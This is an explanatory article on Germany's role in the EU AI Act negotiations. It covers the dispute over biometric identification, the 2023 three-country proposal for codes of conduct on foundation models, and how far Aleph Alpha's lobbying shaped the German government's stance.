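# Germany's position in the EU AI Act negotiations and the dispute over foundation models

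## What was being negotiated, and what did Germany ask for before November 2023?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament negotiated the text until early 2024. For most of that time, the public argument about Germany's position was about police use of facial recognition. That changed in November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, on which others can build many applications.

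The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems into four classes by use, as Haziyev (2025) describes in *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a Vienna master's thesis. It would ban a few practices, such as the scoring of citizens' social behaviour by public authorities. High-risk uses, such as software that sifts job applications or rates borrowers, would be legal only if the company selling the system first met a list of requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be disclosed to the people who encounter them. All other systems, such as spam filters, would face no new obligations, only voluntary codes.

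A foundation model has no obvious place in this scheme because the model itself has no particular use. GPT-4, for example, is one of the models underlying the application ChatGPT, but another company can also use it to build a recruitment tool, which would be high-risk. Lawmakers had to decide whether to put duties on the developer of the model, on whoever turns it into a product, or on both. Proposals still differed widely in May 2023. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, Muller (2023) told the digital committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, that some proposals would leave general-purpose AI systems (usable products that can serve many purposes) out of the Act entirely, while others would give them a separate status.

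### How the EU decides

After the Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, have to agree on it. In the Council, national officials went through the AI Act line by line, and the country holding the six-month presidency wrote successive compromise versions. On 6 December 2022, ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position, known as a general approach. The Parliament settled its own position in June 2023. The Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a single text in closed meetings known as the trilogue. Both the Parliament and the Council had to approve that text. In the Council, the member states' ambassadors to the EU voted on it first, on 2 February 2024, in a committee called Coreper.

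The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, must vote yes, and they must together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany has nearly a fifth of the population, and together with France and Italy it has about 47%, so the three needed only one more state, of any size, to block the Act. An abstention does not count towards the 55% or the 65%, so it has the same effect as a no vote. This matters for Germany because its government normally abstains when its ministries cannot agree.

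### Who spoke for Germany

Angela Merkel's government was in office when the Commission published its proposal. The traffic-light coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) took office in December 2021, after the September election, and negotiated the general approach.

The Economics Ministry under Robert Habeck (Greens) and the Justice Ministry under Marco Buschmann (FDP) shared the lead on the AI Act. The Digital Ministry under Volker Wissing (FDP) also had to agree to the German position, and Wissing spoke for Germany when the Council adopted its general approach. The Interior Ministry under Nancy Faeser (SPD) had its own interest in what the law would allow the police to do. Each of these ministries could hold up a common position. They still had none on the finished compromise in January 2024, when Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported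 that the Chancellery had intervened.

### The promise on biometric identification

Before taking office, the three parties made a promise about the Act in their coalition treaty of November 2021. The treaty contains two passages on the subject, and the later quarrel was over the difference between them. In the first, quoted in *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, the parties announced that European law should rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring of citizens by the state. In the second, quoted in Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), they rejected blanket video surveillance and the use of biometric capture "zu Überwachungszwecken" (for surveillance purposes). The first passage does not distinguish between identifying people live on camera and identifying them later from stored footage.

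At first the government seemed to mean the promise broadly. On 16 March 2022 Christian Meyer-Seitz, a head of department in the Justice Ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany would not use remote biometric identification. He explained that the draft Act permitted it for purposes such as finding missing children or fighting terrorism, but only where national law authorised it. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported this under a headline about Germany's separate wish for an extra chapter for security agencies.

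By the end of that summer the ministries had not agreed on what to ask for. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a working paper of 19 September, reproduces Germany's comments on the presidency's second compromise text. Germany commented in some detail on the liability of the authorised representatives whom providers outside the EU must appoint, and on how banks should assess their own systems. On biometric identification, it only reserved the right to comment later, because "final discussions are still ongoing".

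The outcome of those discussions disappointed the organisations that had welcomed the coalition treaty. On 8 November 2022, 24 of them wrote an open letter to the government (AlgorithmWatch, *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum*, 2022) listing four gaps in the Council's draft ban. The ban covered only real-time identification. It bound only law enforcement and those acting on its behalf, so other authorities and private companies could still use it. It contained a series of exceptions even for the police, and a state could avoid the whole Act by invoking national security.

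Germany sent the Council its written comments on the same day. The civil rights organisation Digitalcourage obtained the paper and published it in January 2023. The government took the opposite position from the letter on the first of the four gaps, saying that EU law should not exclude retrospective identification, for example when investigators evaluate evidence. It went further than the Council's text on real-time identification and asked for a complete ban in public spaces.

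Several other requests in the German comments were stricter than what the Council adopted. According to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*, which summarises reporting by the news site Euractiv, Germany asked for a ban on AI that replaces a judge in assessing whether someone will commit or repeat a crime, and a ban on authorities using AI as a lie detector or to recognise emotions. Germany also wanted to ban systems that monitor employees' performance, though eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*, the newsletter of a German internet industry association, describes this ban as covering only systematic monitoring without a specific reason. On these points Germany was closer to the Parliament than to most other governments.

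Germany had also asked for separate rules for public authorities. AlgorithmWatch's *the Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* (2022) concluded that by late 2022 Germany wanted these rules to be looser, citing a report in the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background that Berlin had called for lighter requirements in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Soon afterwards, on 19 October, the presidency's compromise text exempted these fields from the planned transparency rules. Germany's request may have influenced the text, though other governments wanted such exemptions too. AlgorithmWatch also wrote that sources in government and parliament had traced both this demand and the softer line on biometrics to the Interior Ministry. This does not prove the ministry was responsible, because the sources are anonymous and AlgorithmWatch was campaigning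 against the exemptions. The ministry did have something at stake. The government later told parliament that its police modernisation programme contained four AI projects, some of which would probably be classed as high-risk under the Act.

### A yes with a statement attached

Coreper agreed on the text on 18 November 2022 with Germany's support, although Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) noted that Berlin hoped for further adjustments. The ministers adopted it on 6 December. Germany voted yes and added a three-sentence statement to the minutes, the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022). Germany supported the text but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects", which it trusted the negotiations with Parliament and the Commission would take up. The statement did not name these aspects but referred to Germany's comments of 8 November, which were not yet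 public.

The text that Germany voted for kept the ban on real-time identification but widened the exceptions. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, police, border and asylum authorities could use such systems on a person who refuses to be identified during an identity check or cannot prove who they are, and prisons and border control areas no longer counted as public spaces. Germany therefore accepted, for the time being, a weaker ban than it had asked for. It had reason to wait for the trilogue, since the Parliament agreed with it on several points. But Basic Thinking pointed out that a single government has less influence in the trilogue than while the Council is still writing its position.

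The Left party's parliamentary group later asked the federal government to justify its support for retrospective identification. The Economics Ministry replied on 25 August 2023, denying any breach of the coalition treaty (Bundesregierung, 2023, parliamentary paper [Drucksache] 20/8179). The government argued that the treaty rejects biometric capture for surveillance purposes, and that Germany had asked only that EU law not rule out retrospective identification, for instance in evaluating evidence. It said any use by the German state would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution.

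This is a defensible reading of the treaty's second passage, since searching for a suspect in footage of a crime is arguably not surveillance. But the reply does not address the first passage, which the 24 organisations had invoked and which promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces by European law. The government was also asked whether it supported the clause letting each state decide for itself on real-time use, and it referred the questioners to its general introductory remarks.

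The final Act is close to Germany's request on retrospective identification but not on real-time identification. Police may use real-time identification in public spaces only to search for certain victims and missing persons, to avert a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and their country must first have passed a law allowing it. A country can also set stricter rules or pass no such law, which is roughly what Meyer-Seitz had announced for Germany in March 2022. The Act allows retrospective identification as a high-risk use. Investigators must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect, and every search must be linked to a particular offence.

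AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024), addressed to the Bundestag on the day of the European Parliament's vote, called the exceptions an invitation to expand surveillance across Europe. A later Left party motion in the Bundestag objected that the Act does not clearly separate "real-time" from "retrospective" use. The dispute has since moved into national law. In April 2026, under a later government, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that draft bills from the Interior and Justice Ministries on digital investigative powers violated EU law, and urged the government to withdraw them (*Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, 2026).

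### General-purpose AI before the dispute

General-purpose AI was a side issue during these negotiations. The presidency text of summer 2022 gave image and speech recognition as examples of what a general-purpose AI system did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers adopted the general approach, which still described general-purpose AI in those terms.

The general approach covered general-purpose AI systems, especially when built into a high-risk application, but it left their providers' obligations to be settled later. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Commission would adapt the obligations through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it issues under powers the law gives it. The Commission would first have to hold a consultation and assess the likely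 effects, taking account of technical feasibility and the state of the market. A government could therefore vote for the general approach without having decided how strict the rules should be.

Germany still had some doubts. apDC's *Tech Brief* (2023), a repost of a Euractiv newsletter, quotes recent German documents, including an internal paper of 2 December 2022 that the government had shared with the Bundestag. The government warned that providers of general-purpose AI systems might face problems resulting in "investment and innovation attentisms", meaning that companies would hold back and wait. It wanted requirements to be predictable, relevant and proportionate, and it found responsibilities along the supply chain hard to trace. In the quoted passages, Germany complained about uncertainty and burden but did not ask to leave general-purpose AI out of the law or to replace binding duties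 with codes of conduct.

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed to put duties on foundation models themselves and to make providers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) disclose their use of copyrighted training data. When the Left party questioned the government that summer, the government replied that its formal baseline was the general approach plus the improvements its statement had called for. In many of its other answers, it said in effect that the ministries were still in discussions.

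The German government opposed classifying all generative AI as high-risk, because it thought the Act should regulate high-risk AI only in particular fields of use. It was examining specific requirements for generative systems, which would have to be proportionate and workable along the value chain. They also must not cause "Innovationsattentismen" (a wait-and-see approach to innovation), a term it had also used in December. It had no agreed view on disclosing copyrighted training data or on emotion recognition, although nine months earlier it had asked the Council to ban authorities from using emotion recognition. It reserved its position on the Parliament's exemption for open-source systems.

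Under regulation by use, a school's legal duties would depend on what it used an AI system for. The Left party asked whether a school that used ChatGPT in class could have the duties of a provider of high-risk AI. The government replied that under the general approach it would, if it used the system for one of the educational purposes on the Act's high-risk list.

The government was most explicit about foundation models, which it did not at that point regard as high-risk systems because they lack the concrete purpose that would put them on the list. It said the Council's general approach dealt with their risks by regulating general-purpose AI systems instead. The three-country paper of November also started from the distinction between a model and its use. But in August the government was still examining the question. It called the choice between the Council's approach and the Parliament's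 a central matter for the trilogue and said other options were also being discussed.

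## What did Germany, France and Italy propose for foundation models?

By the autumn of 2023 the negotiators had two plans for foundation models. The Parliament wanted the same duties for every model. Spain, which held the Council presidency, wanted light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most capable. The German government was still weighing its options in August, but in November it joined France and Italy in rejecting both plans and proposing a third.

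### Article 28b and the tiered approach

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the procedure. The position contained a new Article 28b for developers of foundation models.

The core duties were already in the committee draft that Muller welcomed before the Bundestag in May. A developer would have to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to involve independent experts, document any risks it could not remove, and use only datasets it had examined for suitability and possible bias. According to a comparison of the competing plans by Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, the Parliament also wanted a public EU database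 of models, with entries on matters such as each model's size, training computing power and test results.

Developers had to meet all these duties before release, whether they offered the model alone or inside a product. The law firm Fieldfisher called the duties extremely far-reaching in its commentary on the May draft, *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. It thought that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the draft had been in force.

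The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) summarises the Spanish presidency's first version, which had three tiers. Every developer would have to document its model and training, report the results of internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and test the model against benchmarks. "Very capable" models, which Spain wanted to identify by the computing power used in training, would also face red-teaming by approved outsiders. The third tier covered general-purpose AI systems with very many users.

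At the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules, and the Parliament was ready to give up its uniform ones. Spain presented a draft on 5 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would have required all developers to supply technical documentation on their models' performance and limits and to prove that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The two sides still disagreed on who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

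Two days later Spain added a plan for supervision. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the Commission alone would investigate compliance with certain duties of model developers and enforce them, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to the model. In the first week of November, the tiered approach had a text and a proposed enforcer, but its threshold was not settled.

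### From the Rome meeting to the walkout

The three governments had by then begun to coordinate. On 30 October Robert Habeck met his Italian and French counterparts, Adolfo Urso and Bruno Le Maire, in Rome, with industry representatives from the three countries. It was their second such meeting, after one in Berlin in June on critical raw materials. *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, from the Italian Embassy in Paris, reproduces the joint press release. In it, Habeck said that the three were closely aligned on innovation-friendly regulation, "including general purpose AI", and that rules should apply where specific risks arise in the application of the technology.

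In Rome, the ministers did not publicly reject the tiered approach or mention codes of conduct for models. But the November paper was evidently written with the press release at hand. Both documents contain the commitment to reducing "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate", with the same stray capital in "Companies".

Sources disagree on which day the talks broke down. Taylor Wessing says it was 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group that the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) gives 10 November. Taylor Wessing seems to have merged two meetings, because the working group consists of national officials and the Parliament has no seat in it. Table.Media reported on 13 November that the Parliament's side had walked out of a technical trilogue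 on Friday 10 November because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Kai Zenner, a participant and adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, confirmed the day in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, where he spoke of "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room".

It therefore seems most likely that governments attacked the tiered approach in the working group on Thursday 9 November, which left Spain with nothing it could offer, and that the Parliament's team walked out on Friday 10 November. IAPP names France and Germany as the leaders of the pushback. Zenner said he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most that Friday, but at 50% by the following Wednesday.

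### What the paper proposed

The three governments circulated their non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It is short, and its English is rough in places. For example, the governments write that they "oppose instoring un-tested norms", where "instoring" apparently comes from the French *instaurer*, to introduce.

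Germany, France and Italy viewed the Act as a law about the uses of AI, not the underlying technology, because the risks arise in use. They therefore distinguished models from general-purpose AI systems. They were willing to regulate the systems, but for foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They proposed this only "in the meantime", which left open the possibility of binding norms later. They also opposed a two-tier approach, but gave no reason in their paper.

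The codes could draw on two existing texts. The first came from the G7's Hiroshima process. On the day of the Rome meeting, G7 leaders had welcomed 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, which Alzheimer Europe's *G7 Leaders’ Statement welcomes outcome of Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes as voluntary. The second was Article 69 of the draft Act, on voluntary codes for AI systems that are not high-risk. Neither text imposed obligations, so the mandatory part had to come from the paper itself.

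Every developer would have to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. The card would contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments left the exact contents to best practice among developers, but gave as examples the number of parameters (the adjustable values learned in training), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming to assess security.

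An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make any suspected violation public. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system could follow only after an observation period, an analysis and an impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct breaches that others had reported. The codes were also meant to protect models against abuse, but breaches of that part would not count towards sanctions.

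The governments called the model card the mandatory element, which suggests a legal duty on every developer. A Reuters report, carried in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), describes the commitments as voluntary but binding on providers that sign up, which would let a developer avoid the duty by not signing. The governments' paper better supports the reading that every developer would have the duty, but it does not specify whether the duty would be in the Act or only in a code, and much of the later criticism depends on this point.

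Germany's Digital and Economics Ministries defended the proposal. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate only the uses of AI if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, state secretary in the Economics Ministry, said the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in an area that nobody had yet defined technologically or legally.

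The Parliament rejected the paper, but Table.Media judged on 21 November that statutory rules on models could not win a qualified majority in the Council either. The Commission had produced a compromise text on 19 November. According to Taylor Wessing, this text adopted the idea of model cards, made them mandatory for all developers and kept extra duties for models with systemic risk. Spain kept refining its own version, which still lacked the three governments' support when the member states' ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

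### A biased tool for screening CVs

Suppose a firm of twelve people builds software that ranks job applications. It pays for access to a large model instead of training its own. After some months, a customer notices that the software ranks women below men with the same qualifications, and the firm traces the fault to the model.

The firm's obligations are much the same under all three plans. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the firm, as the system's provider, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In the version the European Parliament adopted, a provider whose system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and the national authorities. The plans differ in what they require of the company that made the model.

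Under Article 28b, that company should have looked for the problem before release. Discrimination is a foreseeable risk to a fundamental right, and the article required checks for bias in the data. If the company skipped those checks, it broke the law whatever the small firm did. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out that these duties applied to the model's provider, not its users, though users could come under the high-risk rules. A developer that had tested properly and documented a bias it could not remove might still have complied, because Article 28b did not require an unbiased model.

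Under the tiered approach, the developer's duties depend on the model's tier. The developer of an ordinary model would have to document its performance and limits but would have no general duty to reduce bias. The developer of a top-tier model would have to assess systemic risks and undergo audits, and the Commission could ask to examine the model. Whether the ranking of women's CVs counts as a systemic risk is arguable. Spain's draft of 5 November would also have required a provider that licensed a general-purpose AI system for high-risk uses to name the possible high-risk areas and give the downstream firm the information it needed to comply.

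Under the three-country paper, the firm building on a foundation model would get a model card. If the card reports the results of a bias study, the firm can read them before it builds anything and may choose a different model. But a developer that honestly publishes an unfavourable result has met its obligation and need not repair the model. If the card is missing or misleading, the firm can report the developer, and the authority should publish the suspected breach, but nobody is fined. The firm must still fix its own product or take it off the market, and it may be unable to fix it.

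### The arguments for the paper

The governments argued mainly that risk depends on how a model is used. This argument has some merit, because the same model can write birthday poems and rank job applicants, and only the company selling the ranking product knows that applicants need protection. The model's developer can hardly test for every use. The German government had already used this reasoning in August.

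But where a harm appears does not determine who can prevent it. Muller checked each of the draft's requirements for high-risk systems and found only a few that would, in theory, be difficult for a developer that does not know how its model will be used. Only the developer could meet several of the others, because they have to be built into the model. The check was preliminary and did not consider whether anyone could meet the requirements at all. Still, it suggests that uncertainty about use justified exempting developers from only a few duties, while the paper exempted them from nearly all.

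The argument about untested norms is stronger, at least against the tiers. Spain had to separate ordinary models from very capable ones without an accepted measure of capability. The European AI Forum, in a statement that Aleph Alpha also signed, objected that computing power does not indicate risk, though it did not oppose tiers as such. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) also questioned the thresholds. Even a supporter of binding rules, the law professor Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina, conceded that methods for testing models lagged behind the models. He defended computing power as a stopgap that would create a presumption, and smaller models could be added if they proved dangerous.

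Hacker preferred a threshold of 10^24 computing operations. He said Spain had originally considered 10^26, which would probably have excluded every model then on the market, including GPT-4.

The argument is much weaker against disclosure duties. Stanford CRFM found that the Parliament, Spain and the three governments agreed on transparency, and it estimated the technical cost of each item a developer might have to disclose. It rated most items "minimal" and a few, such as summarising the training data, "some cost", because developers already collect most of this information for their own purposes. The estimates were informal and left out the cost of lawyers. CRFM suggested basing the threshold on a model's impact, for example its number of users, and letting a new EU authority set and change the figure. That would have allowed the EU to legislate in 2023 without fixing an untested number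 in law.

According to Reuters, the governments also argued that lighter rules for smaller European providers would look like an advantage but could reduce trust in them and so lose them customers. The published paper does not contain this argument. Reuters presents it as a reply to the Parliament, which had supposedly wanted a code of conduct to bind only the big, mostly American providers at first. That describes Article 28b poorly, since the article was not a code and covered every developer, and it fits the Spanish tiers better. Customers may well prefer a strictly supervised supplier, but that is a reason to impose the same strict duties on everybody, as the Parliament had proposed in June, or to let small providers choose to meet the higher standard, not a reason for weak duties for all.

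### The critics

*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes a letter of 28 November in which AI experts warned the German government that, if the Act no longer covered foundation models, a weakened or failed law "would be regarded as a historic failure". The three governments were not proposing to drop foundation models altogether, since developers would have to provide model cards and the Act would still cover systems built on the models. This does not resolve the experts' concern, because in the CV example the fault is in the model, the one component whose developer would face no sanction.

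In the Verfassungsblog article, published on 5 December, Jascha Bareis wrote that the proposal was a declaration of lofty ethical principles, with no external check and no sanctions, and that it moved all compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of downstream users. Both points go too far. A bias study or a parameter count is not an ethical principle, the governance body could have checked the cards, and the developer would have borne the cost of producing them. Bareis is more convincing in asking how a rule can be mandatory when nobody enforces it, since the paper says only that many of its safeguards "could" apply.

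Two days later, while the final trilogue was still going on, Hacker and Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, took questions from journalists at a Science Media Center briefing. Wachter called the proposal a *lex imperfecta*, a legal term for a rule without a penalty, and said that it rewarded companies for ignoring it. Hacker recalled that Elon Musk had withdrawn Twitter from the EU's code against disinformation. That comparison works if the codes were voluntary. If the model card was a legal duty, a developer could not have withdrawn, and the paper's defenders could add that public suspicion hurts a company whose customers are other businesses. But someone must first notice the breach, and a small firm that depends on a supplier's model has reason to hesitate before reporting the supplier.

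Wachter also compared a faulty model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, and wanted both to clean the spring and to make every household install a filter. Firms that use a model often cannot inspect it directly. She said that testing it through its interface is like questioning the doorman of a building that one may not enter. Stanford CRFM made the related point that model developers often have the stronger bargaining position in contracts. A good model card does give the firm information it cannot get by testing, as a defender of the paper could argue, but it gives the firm no means of repairing the model.

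Hacker cited a new study by the Future Society, a think tank, in which a top model costs about €60 million to develop and complying with the Parliament's rules would add roughly 1%, or €600,000. He thought that Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral could afford this. The developer of a cheaper model might pay a much larger share, because compliance costs would not fall in proportion to development costs. That is a fair objection to Article 28b, which applied to models of every size, but it has little force against the tiered approach, which imposed the expensive duties on models that cost the most to develop.

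Hacker also objected that the governments had misjudged their own economic interest. Germany and France each had a couple of promising model developers, but most European AI companies build on other people's models or use different techniques. Sparing the developers meant leaving more of the regulatory work to that much larger group. He suspected that the governments mainly wanted to show venture capital investors that Europe stood for more than regulation. He shared that aim, because he considered Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models dangerous, but he would have pursued it with public investment and with technical standards that shield a company from liability if it follows them. He noted that the German government had not even managed to support LEAM, an initiative for large European models that needed €200 million to €300 million.

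## How far did Aleph Alpha's lobbying shape the German position?

Philipp Hacker suspected that the German government backed the three-country paper to impress investors. Lobby watchdogs instead pointed to Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company whose founder met the chancellor and several ministers in the months around the paper. There is good evidence that the company had access to the government, but much weaker evidence that it changed the government's position, because the Economics Ministry had its own reasons for wanting German models and far larger companies were making the same arguments.

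Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019. The company developed the Luminous series of large language models and sold its technology only to companies and public authorities. According to the wiki article *Aleph Alpha*, it raised €5.3 million in 2020 and another €23 million in 2021. It had raised nothing more by the spring of 2023, when Microsoft's investment in OpenAI stood at $10 billion, more than 300 times Aleph Alpha's total.

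### What Andrulis told the Bundestag

Andrulis gave written evidence to the Bundestag's digital committee for its hearing of 24 May 2023, three weeks before the European Parliament adopted Article 28b, its list of duties for developers of foundation models. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, he asked how a small or medium-sized company could prove that it had reduced all the foreseeable risks on that list. He said it would need in-house or outside expertise in law, environmental protection, health and safety, at a cost he called unforeseeable. He raised the same objection to the duties on technical documentation, summaries of copyrighted training data and evaluation by independent experts.

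He was not surprised that rich companies from outside Europe were calling for strong regulation. He said that, unlike start-ups, they had "Heerscharen von Juristen" (armies of lawyers) to satisfy the authorities and, if necessary, fight them in court. He added that customers were raising the future rules in contract negotiations, so the Act was already costing European companies money.

The point about lawyers holds for fixed costs. Since its founding, Aleph Alpha had raised less than half of the €60 million that the Future Society assumed for a single top model, so the think tank's low estimate of compliance costs is a poor guide to what Article 28b would have cost the company. But Andrulis gave no figure of his own.

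He also did not ask the committee to leave foundation models unregulated. He wrote that companies using generative AI in high-risk fields can act responsibly only if the developer is open about its methods and the companies can inspect and control the environment the model runs in. This is close to the reasoning behind a model card. It was also a sales argument for Aleph Alpha, which courted customers who wanted independence and data security.

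### Twelve meetings

LobbyControl, a German organisation that monitors lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Its Brussels counterpart, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), reports that the company met Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing, among others. In August, Andrulis also met the entire government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg.

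The count does not show what the two sides discussed. The AI Act was surely among the subjects, but Aleph Alpha's first entry in the lobby register also lists the government's AI strategy and support for start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no matching count for other companies or for civil society in Berlin, so it is hard to judge how unusual 12 meetings were. Such a comparison exists for Brussels, where LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024) found that senior Commission officials held 120 meetings on AI regulation in 2023, 93 with companies and their associations and 21 with civil society.

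The government initiated some of the contact. In a memo of 13 April, BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), Economics Ministry officials proposed a 45-minute video round table with start-ups such as Aleph Alpha and board members of ten companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. The board members would come from the AI working group of the industry federation BDI. The officials also advised publicly showing the ministry's commitment to AI. That aim would have given the ministry a reason to seek out the country's best-known model developer, regardless of what the company wanted from it.

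According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the company's entry in Germany's official lobbying register, Aleph Alpha spent only €30,001 to €40,000 on lobbying in 2023 and used 0.35 of a full-time post. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government but not of the EU institutions. The entry lists no individual meetings, and its figures do not show what two associations Aleph Alpha belonged to did for their members: Bitkom, for the digital industry, and the KI Bundesverband, for AI companies. Spending is also a poor measure of access, since a meeting with the chancellor costs almost nothing.

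The company's data are also unreliable. In its first entry, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), it put its lobbying staff at 51 to 60 people. A headcount normally exceeds a figure in full-time posts, but probably not by this much, and both entries name just five lobbyists. The company may have misread the form. The date of the first entry matters more, because Aleph Alpha registered on 17 August 2023, two months into the period that LobbyControl examined. Some of the meetings may therefore have taken place before the public could see that the company was lobbying on the AI Act. The traffic-light coalition has since reformed the register, and LobbyControl's *Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) acknowledges that lobbyists must now disclose much more about their aims and funding.

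### The lobby papers and the three-country paper

LobbyControl also obtained some of Aleph Alpha's lobby papers. On 29 January 2024, four days before the Coreper vote, it published an article about new documents that in its view showed "große Nähe" (great closeness) between the company and the government. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Aleph Alpha demanded in the lobby papers that the EU regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The group also says the German government took up this point.

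The three-country paper is based on the same principle. But the German government had already voted for something similar when it approved the general approach in December 2022, before any of the 12 meetings.

Other companies had made the same argument. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* cites minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate risky applications instead of the technology itself. OpenAI had argued the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. The resemblance between Aleph Alpha's demand and the three-country paper is therefore weak evidence that one came from the other.

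The governments' position also differed from Aleph Alpha's. The governments wanted every developer to publish a model card, which is an obligation on the model, even if a mild one. They also rejected the two-tier approach outright, whereas the European AI Forum's statement, which Aleph Alpha had signed, did not. On that point the German government opposed the Spanish plan more strongly than the company did in public.

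LobbyControl nevertheless claims that Aleph Alpha's lobbying changed the outcome. In a joint press release published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), its campaigner Felix Duffy said that the company's privileged access "led to a watering down of the rules". Katzemich and colleagues wrote that Aleph Alpha and Mistral had used their access to free themselves from obligations in time. Neither text offers evidence of this influence, such as a draft that changed after a meeting or an official who remembered being persuaded.

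LobbyControl's best argument is the timing. In late August the government said the choice between the Council's and the Parliament's approaches was still open, and by November it had a firm position. Several of the meetings may well have taken place in between. But the Rome meeting with France and Italy and the first Spanish draft with tiers also came in that period.

### Other pressures on the government

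Officials at the Economics Ministry feared dependence on American models well before the summer. Their briefing of 18 April for the round table, BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), cites a study that traced 73% of large AI models since 2017 to the United States and 15% to China. It puts private AI investment in 2022 at $47 billion in the United States and $2 billion in Germany. The officials wrote that German companies that depended on foreign models would lose part of the value chain, have to share sensitive data with foreign providers and find it hard to switch. They named Luminous as one of the few relatively successful German models and thought Germany still had a short time to catch up.

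The ministry therefore already had a motive to protect German developers before the meetings that LobbyControl counted. It is less clear whether it already wanted to protect them from regulation. In the briefing, the officials called for investment, above all by business, and mentioned the AI Act only in passing. They advised the state secretaries not to bring up public money, because there might be none in the budget. Lighter rules would have cost the budget nothing, which may have made them attractive later, but the officials did not make that argument in the briefing.

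The ministry's view was also not wholly independent of the industry. The figures on American dominance came from the feasibility study for LEAM, the initiative for large European models. The KI Bundesverband had produced the study with funding from the ministry, and the ministry planned to have the association open the round table with a short presentation.

Larger German companies had their own interests. *Critical Two Weeks*, from the investor site Eulerpool, lists SAP and Siemens beside Aleph Alpha among those trying to influence the Act. But not all German businesses wanted the law to fail. In January 2024 the KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that a collapse might do more damage, since it could leave companies uncertain for months about deploying AI products.

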